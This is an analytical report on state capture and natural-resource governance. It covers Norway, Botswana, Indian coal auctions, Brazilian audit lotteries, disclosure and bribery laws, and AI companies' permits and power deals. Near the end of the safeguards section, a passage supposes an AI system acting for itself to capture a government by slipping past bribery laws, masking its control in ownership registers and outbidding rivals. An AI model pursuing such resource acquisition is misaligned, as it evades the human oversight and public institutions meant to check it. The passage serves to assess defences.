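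Some Norwegians thought the rule was close to theft. Professor Bredo Morgenstierne objected that the state had never owned most of the waterfalls, so nothing was "reverting" to it, and said it was taking "someone else's goods". In 1918 the Supreme Court upheld reversion by four votes to three, as *1918 Waterfall Case (Norway)* describes. The majority reasoned that owners had accepted reversion voluntarily as a condition of their licences, so it was not expropriation.

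### From waterfalls to oil

Norway claimed the seabed off its coast in 1963. At first it didn't bargain very hard with the oil companies. Officials worked out the early rules in close collaboration with them and in 1965 licensed large areas to encourage exploration. Attitudes changed after Phillips Petroleum found the huge Ekofisk field in 1969. According to Thomassen's *The Iraqi Connection* (2025), parliament unanimously adopted a programme of "national control" in 1971 and created a state oil company, Statoil, the next year.

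From 1973, Statoil normally received half of every new licence. Private companies held the rest, and Statoil had no special authority over its partners. This let the state see the business from the inside while leaving foreign companies a reason to invest.

Thomassen also shows that two Iraqis helped shape the system. Farouk Al-Kasim, a geologist with a Norwegian wife, asked the Ministry of Industry in 1968 whether it needed him. He became its first petroleum geologist and helped draft the plan for Statoil, the state oil company. Hasan Zakariya, a lawyer who had worked for the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, advised officials on how the state could take part in licences. Thomassen doesn't think either man was decisive, because Norwegian politicians already wanted a state company.

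In Norway, a ministry made oil policy, the Petroleum Directorate regulated the industry, and Statoil handled commercial operations. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* credits this separation with reducing conflicts of interest. The Guptas, by contrast, gained a great deal because Eskom, as a mine's customer, could put pressure on the mine's owner and then help finance the mine's buyer.

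Other countries can't necessarily copy this arrangement. In *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (2011), Thurber, Hults and Heller compared ten oil-producing countries and found that some did well without separating these roles. Separation worked in countries that had both capable institutions and real political competition. Countries with weak institutions may do better to keep the roles together, according to a summary by PESD, the Stanford research programme behind the study. One possible reason is that a country with few trained people cannot staff three strong bodies.

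Statoil became powerful enough to worry politicians. Another PESD study calls the real history "messy and political" but finds that the government could curb the company when it needed to. In 1985, for example, the state took direct ownership of much of Statoil's share in the oilfields, so that less of the income passed through the company.

Norway's parliament created the wealth fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The state's oil income goes into the fund, which invests only abroad, and parliament must approve any transfer to the budget. Since 2001 governments have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected long-run return. Investing abroad makes it harder for a minister to steer the money to a friend's company at home. But the fund can't be the reason Norway avoided capture in the first two decades of oil production, because it did not exist yet.

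### Did institutions do the protecting?

Norway's oil is a poor test of whether institutions protect a country from capture, because Norway was already rich, well educated and democratic, and any of these could explain its success. The waterfall laws are a better test because Norway was poorer then. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) reports that Norwegian income per head was 40 per cent below Denmark's in 1900. But even in 1906 Norway had a parliament that could act within days, so the waterfall laws show little about countries with weak institutions.

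Geology may have helped both countries. Mehlum and colleagues cite studies linking civil conflict to onshore oil but not offshore oil, and to diamonds that can be gathered without advanced mining but not those that require it. Norway's oil is offshore and Botswana's diamonds lie in rock that needs industrial mining, which may be part of the reason neither country had a war over its wealth. Geology explains much less about capture, because BSGR and Gertler acquired legal rights to deposits that were also hard to mine, without having to dig anything up.

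In Botswana, the main rival explanation is good leadership. The World Bank chapter gives most of the credit to the country's leaders and some to luck. Acemoglu and colleagues also think Khama and Masire mattered a lot, but argue that older institutions made good decisions easier. Robinson went further in *Botswana as a Role Model for Country Success*, tracing the country's stable government to the development of the Tswana states over 200 years.

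They support their view by comparing Botswana with Lesotho, which has almost the same culture and began with similar institutions. War and colonial rule, however, left Lesotho with a paramount chief who faced far fewer limits. After independence its leader, Leabua Jonathan, lost an election and staged a coup. Hjort (2010), in *Pre‐colonial culture, post‐colonial economic success*, puts more weight on Tswana culture, but the free-market advocacy group Atlas Network's *A lesson from Africa* points out that South Africa has more Tswana speakers than Botswana has people. Culture alone therefore seems insufficient to explain Botswana's success. The comparison with Lesotho can't separate the effect of institutions from that of leaders, though, because Khama and Jonathan may have been very different men.

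The statistical evidence is also inconclusive. Acemoglu and colleagues found that colonial history, geography and ethnic divisions could not explain how well Botswana protected property. The unexplained gap was larger than the difference in property protection between the United States and Ethiopia. Botswana's unusual history could explain the gap, but so could luck. They measured protection between 1985 and 1995, after diamonds had been funding the government for years, so the wealth may have produced some of the good institutions. They acknowledge that they could not test their explanation statistically.

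Institutions may also depend on who benefits from them. *It's the rents, stupid!* argues that reforms will fail if they leave in place the interests that keep bad institutions going. Botswana's cattle owners fit this argument well. A government that copied Botswana's mineral law might gain little if its most powerful supporters made their money from selling permits.

Choosing two successes creates a further problem, because countries that failed may have had the same features. Chirkova notes that early studies of the resource curse counted Venezuela as a success. It was one of the most democratic countries in Latin America in the 1970s, but its income per head peaked in 1977 and had not recovered when she wrote in 2017. Botswana could also stop counting as a success if the diamond market does not recover. *Avoiding the resource curse* concludes that even Norway still relies on oil and gas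 enough to make it hard to say whether it has really escaped the curse.

### What both countries had before the money arrived

| | Botswana, before the diamond income of the mid-1970s | Norway, before oil production began in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ownership | The state owned the minerals from 1967 | The state claimed the seabed in 1963 |
| Elections that could hurt the government | The president's deputy lost his seat in 1969 | The Labour Party lost power in 1965 after two decades in government |
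| Competent officials | Foreign staff stayed until qualified citizens could replace them | A long-established civil service hired foreign experts |
| Leaders with other sources of income | Many members of parliament exported cattle | The country had a varied industrial economy |
| Experience of resisting private buyers | Chiefs kept Rhodes's company out in 1895 | Licences and reversion dated from 1906 |

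Two successes can't prove that any of these features prevented capture, but they can show what a country may be able to do without. Botswana had very few graduates and no change of ruling party, and neither country had a wealth fund when resource revenue began to arrive.

Both countries also had time to prepare. Botswana took over its minerals eight years before it won half of the diamond profits, and Norway claimed its seabed ten years before it produced oil. An AI operator that could survey a deposit and finance a mine within months would leave a government much less time. Few weak governments could write a good law as quickly as Norway did in April 1906.

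## Auctions, audits, disclosure and bribery laws: which safeguards have worked

A government that lacks Norway's or Botswana's institutions can still adopt narrower safeguards within a few years. It can auction mining rights, audit officials at random, and publish its contracts and the names of company owners. Foreign laws against bribery and an opposition party seeking office can also help. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards much better than others.

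### India cancels its coal blocks

A minister who can give a coalfield to a friend can demand a bribe in return. An auction removes most of that opportunity, because the coalfield goes to the highest bidder regardless of whom the minister prefers.

Between 1993 and 2011, India's central government gave out 218 coal blocks without competitive bidding. A committee of officials chose the private companies, and the coal ministry assigned other blocks directly to state enterprises. In 2012 the national auditor reported that the process lacked transparency and objectivity. It estimated that private companies had gained Rs 1.86 trillion (roughly $33 billion at the time), and that the state could have collected part of this by holding auctions earlier.

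In August 2014 India's Supreme Court ruled that the coal block allocations were illegal, and a month later it cancelled nearly all of them. Business Standard's *SC cancels all but four coal block allocations* puts the number at 214, but a minister's written reply to the Parliament of India and the national auditor both give 204. The Supreme Court of India (2021) later said it had found the allocations unfair, arbitrary and contrary to the constitution's guarantee of equality. Nobody had to prove that a particular company had paid a bribe, the requirement that made the case against BSGR so slow.

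The government sold 29 of the mines in February and March 2015. Companies first submitted a technical bid and an opening price. The top half of the qualified bidders, or the top five if that was more, then competed online.

Steel and cement makers bid upwards from a minimum price per tonne. Power companies bid downwards, because the government wanted the cheapest coal for electricity consumers, but their bids reached zero and they began offering the government extra payments. Prayas, an Indian energy research group, found that these payments ranged from Rs 202 to Rs 1,001 a tonne. For 14 of the 19 blocks that went to other industries, the winners paid more per tonne for the right to mine the coal than the state-owned company Coal India charged for similar coal it had already mined.

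### How an auction can go wrong

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *e-Auction of Coal Mines* (2016) called the new system an improvement on the old one but found that some of the competition was not real. In 11 of the 29 mines, two or three of the qualified bidders belonged to the same corporate group. In five of those 11, the auditor counted between one and three separate bidders in the final round. This was possible because the rules let a company bid separately for each of its plants. The ministry tightened those rules in June 2015.

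The auction of the Sarshatalli block in West Bengal shows how little competition could remain. Six companies bid, and according to Prayas, three of them belonged to the group of the power company CESC. Ministry officials then disqualified a fourth bidder, owned by the state of West Bengal, for not paying a levy, but the national auditor later concluded that the rules in force did not support this. That left five bidders, three of them from CESC's group, and CESC won. The Wire reported that the group had bought three shell companies just before the auctions, and that one of its firms had bid from the same private internet address as CESC.

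Officials also kept some control over prices. The auditor found valuation errors that had lowered the upfront payments for 15 mines by Rs 3.8 billion, equal to 41 per cent of all upfront payments due. The ministry replied that bidding would correct any valuation errors. That is a fair answer where bidders compete, but the upfront payment did not depend on the bids.

The government later regained some discretion over who received coal blocks. In August 2022 the Adani Group won a 250-million-tonne block as the only bidder. The Wire's *What the Government’s Powers to Allot Coal Blocks to Lone Bidders Mean* reports that the government had quietly changed the rules so that it could award a block when an auction failed to attract competition. This matters because failed auctions are common. In the tenth round of sales since 2020, companies bought only nine of the 67 mines on offer, according to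 the Ministry of Coal's *Auction of coal blocks* (2025).

An auction does not protect a contract from capture after it is awarded, and a very high bid can increase that risk. Essar Power offered Rs 1,110 a tonne for the Tokisud North block, including a fixed charge of Rs 100. Prayas estimated that the coal would cost Rs 0.88 per kilowatt-hour of electricity, of which the rules would let Essar recover only Rs 0.18 from consumers. A company losing Rs 0.70 per kilowatt-hour has a strong reason to seek easier terms after it wins, as the Guptas did with Eskom at Optimum.

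Auctions have also brought in lower prices over time for two coal blocks in Chhattisgarh. The government rejected a 2015 bid of Rs 1,585 a tonne for one block as too low. The other sold for Rs 2,619 a tonne, but the government later ended that contract, saying the winner had broken its conditions. Jalihal and Tapasya (2021) report in *Coal auctions* that both blocks sold for far less in November 2020. The pandemic may explain part of the fall.

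### What India's auctions raised

In March 2015 the coal ministry's top official said that India's states could receive more than Rs 3.35 trillion from 67 coal blocks over 30 years. Spread evenly, that would be about Rs 112 billion a year. By July 2018 the states had received Rs 57 billion in total, according to The Wire. Prayas had already pointed out that the official forecasts added up payments over the lifetime of the mines without discounting them. Discounting reduced their value by more than a third.

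The Ministry of Coal's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) puts total revenue at Rs 278 billion by November 2025, excluding royalties and taxes. That is about 15 per cent of the auditor's figure of Rs 1.86 trillion. However, the revenue includes money from blocks that the government assigned to state companies without an auction, and most of the mines have decades of coal left.

Slow production explains part of the shortfall. Of the 87 cancelled blocks that the government has since auctioned, 25 were producing coal, compared with 35 of the 52 it gave to state companies. The comparison is unfair to auctions because the government sold many of the auctioned blocks only after 2020. But an auction does not speed up environmental approvals or land purchases, and a winner can wait for better prices.

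India's experience is good evidence that bidders will pay for rights that officials used to give away. It is weaker evidence that auctions reduce capture, because the whole country switched to them at once and nobody can observe what ministers would otherwise have done.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Audits work by making corrupt officials more likely to be caught. The best test comes from Brazil, where in 2003 a federal agency, the CGU, began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

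After each draw, the CGU sent 10 to 15 auditors to the chosen town for one or two weeks. They checked the accounts of randomly selected federally funded projects and visited the sites to see whether a promised school or road existed. In one municipality, they found that a school had gone a full year without the lunches the government had paid for. The CGU published its reports and sent them to prosecutors, police and the courts.

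Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the fact that the lottery sometimes picked the same town twice. Within each round of audits they compared towns that the CGU had audited before with towns facing their first audit. Chance alone had decided which towns had an earlier audit, so a difference between the groups should be an effect of that audit. In simplified form, they estimated

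log(corrupt acts found) = *a* + *b* × earlier audit + state + audit round + town characteristics

Avis and colleagues estimate that an earlier audit reduced the number of corrupt acts by about 8 per cent. It had no detectable effect on ordinary mismanagement, such as badly stored medicine or incomplete forms. They also looked for signs that mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better, and found none.

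An 8 per cent reduction is modest. The average municipality received R$15 million a year from the federal government, and the auditors found that officials had diverted about 30 per cent of the money they checked. The saving was therefore

R$15 million × 0.30 × 0.079 ≈ R$355,000 a year

Even if the money stolen fell as fast as the number of corrupt acts, towns with an earlier audit would still have lost more than R$4 million a year.

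Audits also reduced corruption in some neighbouring municipalities. Each additional neighbour that had already been audited reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in municipalities with an AM radio station and by 10.4 per cent in those with local television. There was no such effect in municipalities without local media, which suggests that mayors changed their behaviour because they heard about their neighbours' audits.

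### Why the audits worked

An earlier audit does not make the next one more likely, so a perfectly informed mayor would ignore it. Avis and colleagues argue that mayors did not know the true risk, because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year, and that they learned from experience. In their model, a mayor's estimate of the chance of an audit in the next term is

(audits seen + *p*) / (chances for an audit seen + *p* + *r*)

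where *p* and *r* describe the mayor's starting belief. Suppose *p* = 2 and *r* = 8, so that the mayor starts out expecting an audit in one term out of five. After a term with an audit, the estimate rises to 3/11, or 27 per cent. After a term without one, it falls to 2/11, or 18 per cent.

The model then asks how much effort, *e*, a mayor puts into stealing. The chance of legal action is *L* × *e*, where *L* rises with the expected risk of an audit, and the legal action costs the mayor *b*₀ + *b*₁*e*. A mayor who cannot stand for re-election chooses

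*e* = (1 − *b*₀*L*) / (2*b*₁*L*)

which falls as *L* rises. Mayors in their first term also have to worry about voters, but Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal costs accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. In their simulations, raising the chance of an audit by a tenth cuts corruption by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among those in their second term.

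Data on prosecutions support this explanation. An audit made a later police crackdown or conviction about 20 per cent more likely, or about 30 more cases on top of 140. The increase was concentrated in municipalities with a judicial district. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* concludes that audits may work less well where the state is less able to enforce the law. Many of the countries that a captor would choose have weak law enforcement.

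Audits have also reduced corruption elsewhere. In an experiment in Indonesia, about 24 per cent of the money for village building projects went missing, and telling villages that an audit was certain reduced that share by 8 percentage points. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could predict when the auditors would come, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

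Audits may push corruption elsewhere. *The Dark Side of the Contract* suggests that audits may make officials afraid to spend, so some suppliers look for work where officials are still willing to deal with them. The drop in corruption among neighbouring towns is evidence against this, though suppliers could move further away.

The main difficulty is applying the result to mines, because Brazil's auditors worked for a federal government that the mayors they checked did not control. A captor who has won over a president may be able to cut the national auditor's budget or choose its head, which is why Saunders and Malone stress how such bodies are funded and how their leaders are appointed and removed. An unfairly awarded concession can also have perfect paperwork. India's national auditor still exposed unfair awards of coal blocks, but it took a Supreme Court willing to act to cancel them.

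### Publishing contracts and owners

Disclosure should make it harder to hide a bad deal or the person who benefits from it. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which governments, companies and campaigners set up in 2003, asks member countries to report what companies paid for oil and minerals and what the government received. It has since extended disclosure to contracts and beneficial owners, and requires members to publish contracts they sign from 2021 onwards.

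The evidence on EITI is mixed. Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe found in 2017 that membership seemed to protect resource-rich countries against corruption. In 2016, Sovacool and colleagues found that the first 16 countries to meet its standard did no better on most measures of governance and development than they had before, or than other countries. Governments choose whether to join, so neither study can separate the effect of EITI from existing differences between governments that join and those that don't.

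The original design also missed the deals that mattered most in Congo. Gertler's company agreed to pay far less for its Mutanda stake than the valuations, but checking that the state had received the agreed price would not have revealed this. Publishing the contract would have helped more, provided that somebody could compare the price with a valuation and make the government respond.

Ownership registers are meant to show who really owns a company such as Pentler, the shell company that paid Touré in Guinea. The European Union and the United States have scaled them back. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the public access to the registers, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly closed theirs to the public. A 2024 EU directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists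 and campaigners who work on money laundering.

The United States had planned a register of company owners that would be open to the authorities but not to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the country and kept the reporting requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business there. An operator could therefore set up a Delaware company to apply for a mining concession abroad without telling the Treasury who owned it.

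Even a good register of company owners depends on honest answers. A company can hide its owner by naming someone else, and the officials who run the register then have to detect the false entry.

### Prosecuting the company at home

If a country's prosecutors will not prosecute a minister's friends for bribery, prosecutors in the briber's home country may do so. The United States made it a crime to bribe foreign officials in 1977, and members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed to do the same in a convention that took effect in 1999.

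The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* of 2014 examined 427 cases that ended in penalties after the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention took effect in 1999. Bribes averaged 10.9 per cent of the value of the transaction and 34.5 per cent of the profit. About one case in five involved oil, gas or mining, more than any other industry. Companies used intermediaries in three-quarters of the cases, and senior managers paid or approved the bribe in about half. These are the cases that prosecutors won, so they may overstate how much companies usually pay. At Simandou the bribe was a far smaller share of the sale price.

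The best evidence that enforcing bribery laws helps people in the host country comes from Christensen, Maffett and Rauter. They found that after the United States began enforcing its law against bribing foreign officials more strictly in the mid-2000s, night-time lights grew brighter around African mines and oilfields whose owners were subject to it. Brighter lights are a common sign of economic growth. This suggests that more of the money from extraction reached local people, though it doesn't show that the companies stopped bribing.

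Enforcement of laws against foreign bribery depends heavily on the politics of a few rich countries. On 10 February 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to stop opening foreign bribery investigations for 180 days while it reviewed its policy. He argued in the order that American companies needed advantages in critical minerals and deep-water ports, which are assets that anyone trying to capture a weak government might also want.

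New guidelines in June let prosecutors resume enforcement. Prosecutors are to prioritize cases involving drug cartels, harm to American companies and threats to national security, and not to pursue routine business practices. The law did not change, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a company that pays a bribe in 2026 could still be charged under the next president.

Strict bribery laws may also push companies to seek influence by legal means. Ismail describes research on South Korea that argues Samsung relied less on bribes after anti-corruption reforms and more on shaping the rules on taxes, inheritance and corporate control. This fits Kaufmann's view that when bribery is risky, powerful firms turn to changing the law instead.

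### Opponents who expect to win

Grzymala-Busse's *Rebuilding Leviathan* (2007) compares nine new post-communist democracies to explain why some governments exploited the state for their parties' benefit much more than others. She attributes the difference to the opposition. Where a rival party was clearly distinct, constantly critical and a plausible next government, ruling parties exploited the state less. They also created auditors and civil service rules earlier, partly because they expected to be out of power soon and wanted protection from their successors.

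By her account, Hungary, Estonia and Slovenia had strong competition and less exploitation, while Bulgaria and Latvia had more exploitation. The 1999 business survey divided the five countries the same way. This agreement is encouraging because the survey covered firms buying laws, which is different from what she measured.

Nine countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and political competition can disappear. Hungary was among her successes, but Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and rewrote the constitution. In South Africa, Zuma survived six motions of no confidence because his party's members of parliament stayed loyal, and only a contest inside that party removed him. Governments can also interfere with elections. Saunders and Malone describe how Sri Lanka's government refused to release the money for local elections in 2023, and how the president rejected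 a Supreme Court ruling against the delay.

Elections also cost money, so captors can gain influence by funding campaigns. Saunders and Malone cite concerns in Indonesia that winning candidates use their office to recover what they spent on the campaign. A rich operator could finance both main parties and have allies in government whichever won.

### Ranking the safeguards

| Safeguard, strongest evidence first | Best evidence | Must someone identify the real owner or briber? |
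|---|---|---|
| Random audits | A lottery among Brazilian municipalities | No, if auditors can punish the official |
| Auctions | Bids for Indian coal blocks after 2014 | Only to detect bidders with the same owner |
| Party competition | A comparison of nine post-communist countries | No |
| Foreign bribery enforcement | Court cases, and night-time lights near African mines | Yes, the briber |
| Disclosure | Conflicting studies of EITI | Yes for ownership registers, no for contracts |

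The order reflects how well researchers have tested each safeguard, not how much it matters. Party competition may well do more than audits to stop the capture of a whole government, since a change of leader came first in both Guinea and South Africa, but researchers can't randomly assign opposition parties to countries to test this.

If people were using AI to capture a government, all five safeguards would work much as they do now. An AI system acting for itself would weaken bribery laws and ownership registers the most. Bribery laws deter people through fear of prison and fines. Prosecutors could still charge the intermediary, as they charged Cilins, but they usually have to prove that the accused knew about the bribe, and an intermediary who did not know whom they were working for might not know what the payments were for either.

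An ownership register could fail to show that an AI system controls a company, even if nobody lies. European rules require a company with no identifiable human owner to enter the name of a senior manager instead. A company controlled by an AI system could enter its director's name, and the record would look complete.

Audits should remain more effective, because the mayor or minister who takes the money is still a person with a career to lose. The same should be true of rules that let courts judge the decision itself, as India's Supreme Court did with the coal blocks, and of rules that apply to every company alike, such as Norway's waterfall law of 1906.

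Auctions would be less of an obstacle to an AI operator with a lot of money, because it could outbid everyone else. The operator would acquire the minerals lawfully, and the country would get a high price for them.

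## How AI companies obtain land, power and minerals from governments today

AI companies already get land, electricity and minerals from governments. In the best-known cases, they have applied for permits, lobbied in public and signed contracts with officials who wanted the investment. The best-documented case is near Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, began running gas turbines long before it had permits for a permanent power plant.

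### Turbines on trailers

xAI powered its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, partly with more than 30 temporary gas turbines. The county health department treated them as exempt from air permits for 364 days, and in July 2025 it permitted 15 permanent ones. The civil rights organisation NAACP and the campaign group Young, Gifted & Green appealed. They argued that the temporary turbines had run illegally and that the permanent ones should therefore wait.

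On 15 December the county's air pollution board rejected the appeal six to one after a seven-hour hearing, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". The county's lawyer said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department that the turbines needed no permit. The EPA has since ruled that such turbines need permits before they run, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a case summary by Earthjustice, whose lawyers are suing xAI.

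By then xAI had done the same thing on a larger scale across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the dispute, the NAACP points out that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is 100 feet long.

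xAI started with 18 turbines in the summer of 2025. It had at least 27 by April 2026, able to generate 495 megawatts or more, and 57 by June. The number peaked at 69, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*.

Meanwhile xAI applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines. Everyone who spoke at a public hearing in Southaven in February 2026 opposed it, many of them because of the noise and pollution. Three weeks later, on 10 March, the state permit board unanimously approved the permit, the Mississippi Free Press reports. The permit requires pollution controls that the temporary turbines did not need, and the company's representative said it went beyond legal requirements.

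In April the NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens take polluters to court. The NAACP wants xAI to stop running the unpermitted turbines, install pollution controls and pay up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer supported the request, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

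On 19 October the court ruled that the Justice Department could not end a citizen's lawsuit on its own. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own request for dismissal and held that the plant was not a mobile source. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but said the court did not have to share it. Her decision only let the case go ahead, so xAI has not yet lost, though the Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* describes it as a finding that the company had probably broken the rules.

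None of this shut the plant down. In July the company had agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, called the agreement "a stark reversal" of the company's promise to run them for only a year (Memphis Flyer, 2026, *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*). Only 11 of the 69 were gone by the end of August. In November the permit board held a two-day hearing on the 41 permanent turbines and upheld its earlier decision to allow them (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

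### Was it capture?

Mississippi regulators were in a hurry to permit xAI's permanent turbines. On 22 December 2025, a state official emailed the EPA a draft of the permit, asking for any comments by 6 January because "upper management" wanted it published by 15 January. The Southern Environmental Law Center obtained the email, and Our Tupelo (2026) published it. Wittenberg (2026) reports in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that the permit board then approved the permit a week after an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House.

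This is evidence of haste and access, but it falls well short of the standard Dávid-Barrett suggests, which requires an accuser to show that a company meant to bend a decision and how it did so. The email does not show that xAI chose the deadline. The NAACP is suing over missing air permits, not over bribes. Reeves gave his reasons openly, telling the court that vital state and national interests were at stake. A state that wants investment and approves it quickly is bargaining, even if it gives too little weight to people living next to the turbines.

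The introduction to *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of six essays, argues that technology billionaires exercise power through state capture, and cites the nearly $400 million they gave to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. In another of the essays, Taggart and Schindler argue almost the reverse, that governments often conscript technology firms into national security projects.

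The Justice Department's intervention fits either account. The Pentagon had its own reason to keep Colossus 2 running, because the US military had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, in the Iran war (DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). Large donations followed by a helpful intervention justify suspicion, but they don't show that the donations paid for the intervention.

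The lawsuit survived because Congress had given citizens a right to sue without the government's consent. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes the court as finding no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the Justice Department dismiss such a case on its own. Neither Reeves nor the Justice Department could replace the NAACP as the plaintiff, whereas in South Africa Zuma could replace officials who refused to help the Guptas. But this safeguard is slow. By the time Brown ruled, xAI had been getting electricity from Southaven for more than a year.

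### KoBold's permits in Zambia and Congo

KoBold Metals, a Californian exploration company, uses machine learning to combine old maps, drilling records and new survey data and decide where to drill. Atal and colleagues name Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its backers.

KoBold's main project in Zambia is Mingomba, a large copper deposit that earlier owners had found. KoBold bought its stake in a private sale in 2022, rather than getting it from the government, and shares ownership with another investor and Zambia's state mining company. KoBold also holds exploration licences elsewhere in Zambia.

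In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, KoBold dealt directly with the government, signing an agreement in principle in July 2025 and receiving permits to explore for lithium the next month. It also wanted the large Manono lithium deposit, but the Australian company AVZ Minerals had gone to arbitration, saying that Congo had wrongly taken its rights there. The United States was negotiating a minerals partnership with Congo at the time, which probably made the government more willing to listen to an American company. KoBold seems to have bargained with the government rather than captured it, since the two announced their agreement publicly, whereas Gertler had bought his stakes from Gécamines in private sales.

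An exploration permit lets a company look for ore. To extract it, KoBold would still need the right to mine, and then roads, power and the consent of whoever is in office when it wants to build. Better software may shorten the search, but it does little to help the company obtain these.

It could also give the company an advantage in negotiations without bribery or deception. Suppose a ministry thinks a deposit is worth $100 million, and the company's model gives good reason to think it is worth $1 billion. The company can offer twice what the ministry expects and still get the deposit for a fifth of its estimated value. A government can protect itself by holding an auction, if rival bidders also have good data, or by taking a percentage of later profits instead of a fixed price.

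### Governments that offer land and power

Some governments seek out AI companies because they want "sovereign AI", which the chip maker NVIDIA defines as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), companies supply the computing equipment, and countries open up their land and resources in return, which often means generating more electricity.

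NVIDIA is working with more than ten governments, including India, Denmark, Thailand, New Zealand, Switzerland and Japan. OpenAI has data-centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. NVIDIA has also lobbied the Japanese government to generate more power, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly that Japan needed new infrastructure.

Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to large areas of land in the Middle East before governments there nationalised the industry. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco, then an American company, called its business a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the nation. It hired historians whose work supported the king's claims to territory, which helped both the king and the company. In Iran, the British company that later became BP answered disputes over profits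 with complicated royalty formulas. Negotiators then argued about the formulas while the company kept control of the oil.

Later contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal ownership, but a government that could not scrutinise a company's operations still had little real authority over it. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in AI. NVIDIA sells the chips, trains local engineers to use them, and licenses software for running AI systems on them from $4,500 per chip per year. For a government with 100,000 chips, that would come to

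100,000 × $4,500 = $450 million a year

at the list price, though a customer that large would surely negotiate. The country could own the building and the chips and still depend on a foreign company to run them. American cloud companies can also cut off a customer, as Microsoft did when it ended an Israeli military unit's access to its cloud service.

The obsolescing bargain, in which a government gains leverage over a foreign investor once the investment is built, may be weaker for data centres than for mines. A government that seizes a copper mine can hire engineers and keep mining for decades, but the chips in a seized data centre will be out of date within a few years, and the supplier may refuse to replace them. The operator is still vulnerable, however, because the government can cut off its electricity at once.

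Yew and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of the comparison with oil. Oil companies came to buy a resource found in particular countries, while AI companies come to sell something they say every country can produce. Host countries probably have less bargaining power than oil states had, because any country with spare electricity can offer to host a data centre, so hosts have to compete with one another.

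Their evidence also shows more about how companies present the deals than about the terms. They studied NVIDIA's blog posts about sovereign AI from 2019 to December 2025, along with published material from other companies. Someone would have to examine the contracts and payments to judge whether a government got a bad price or an official gained personally.

### Nevada's innovation zones

Sovereign AI deals leave the government in charge of the land, at least formally. In 2021 Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed giving much of that authority to technology companies. A company that bought at least 78 square miles (about 20,000 hectares) and invested $1 billion could have imposed its own taxes and set up its own courts and school districts. Sisolak called these "Innovation Zones" an "alternative form of local government".

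The idea came from Jeffrey Berns, a cryptocurrency millionaire whose company, Blockchains, owned a large area of desert east of Reno. Atal and colleagues write that the backlash was immediate and Governor Sisolak soon backed down. Storey County, which would have lost control of the land, opposed the plan, and critics asked where a new desert city would get its water. Sisolak replaced the bill with a study in April 2021, and Blockchains gave up that autumn.

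Berns had the land, the money and the governor's support, but he still needed a new Nevada law, which gave the county and other opponents time to object before construction began. They never had to go to court. The promoters of the Honduran zones also needed a new law, and when the Supreme Court struck down their first attempt, Congress dismissed four of the judges and tried again.

SpaceX sought far fewer powers than Berns did, and succeeded. It wanted a company town, Starbase, around its launch site in Texas. Texas already had a law for creating towns, so SpaceX did not have to persuade the legislature to invent a new kind of government. The residents, most of them SpaceX employees or their relatives, voted to create the town in May 2025. According to Atal and colleagues, documents promoting the idea noted that such a town would appoint its own environmental regulators.

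### Why not just buy?

Most of these companies dealt with rich or well-run states, which supports the objection that a rich AI operator would have little reason to capture a weak government. It can buy land and electricity openly in a country with a reliable grid and honest courts, while capturing a weak government could leave it with power cuts and a licence that the next president may cancel.

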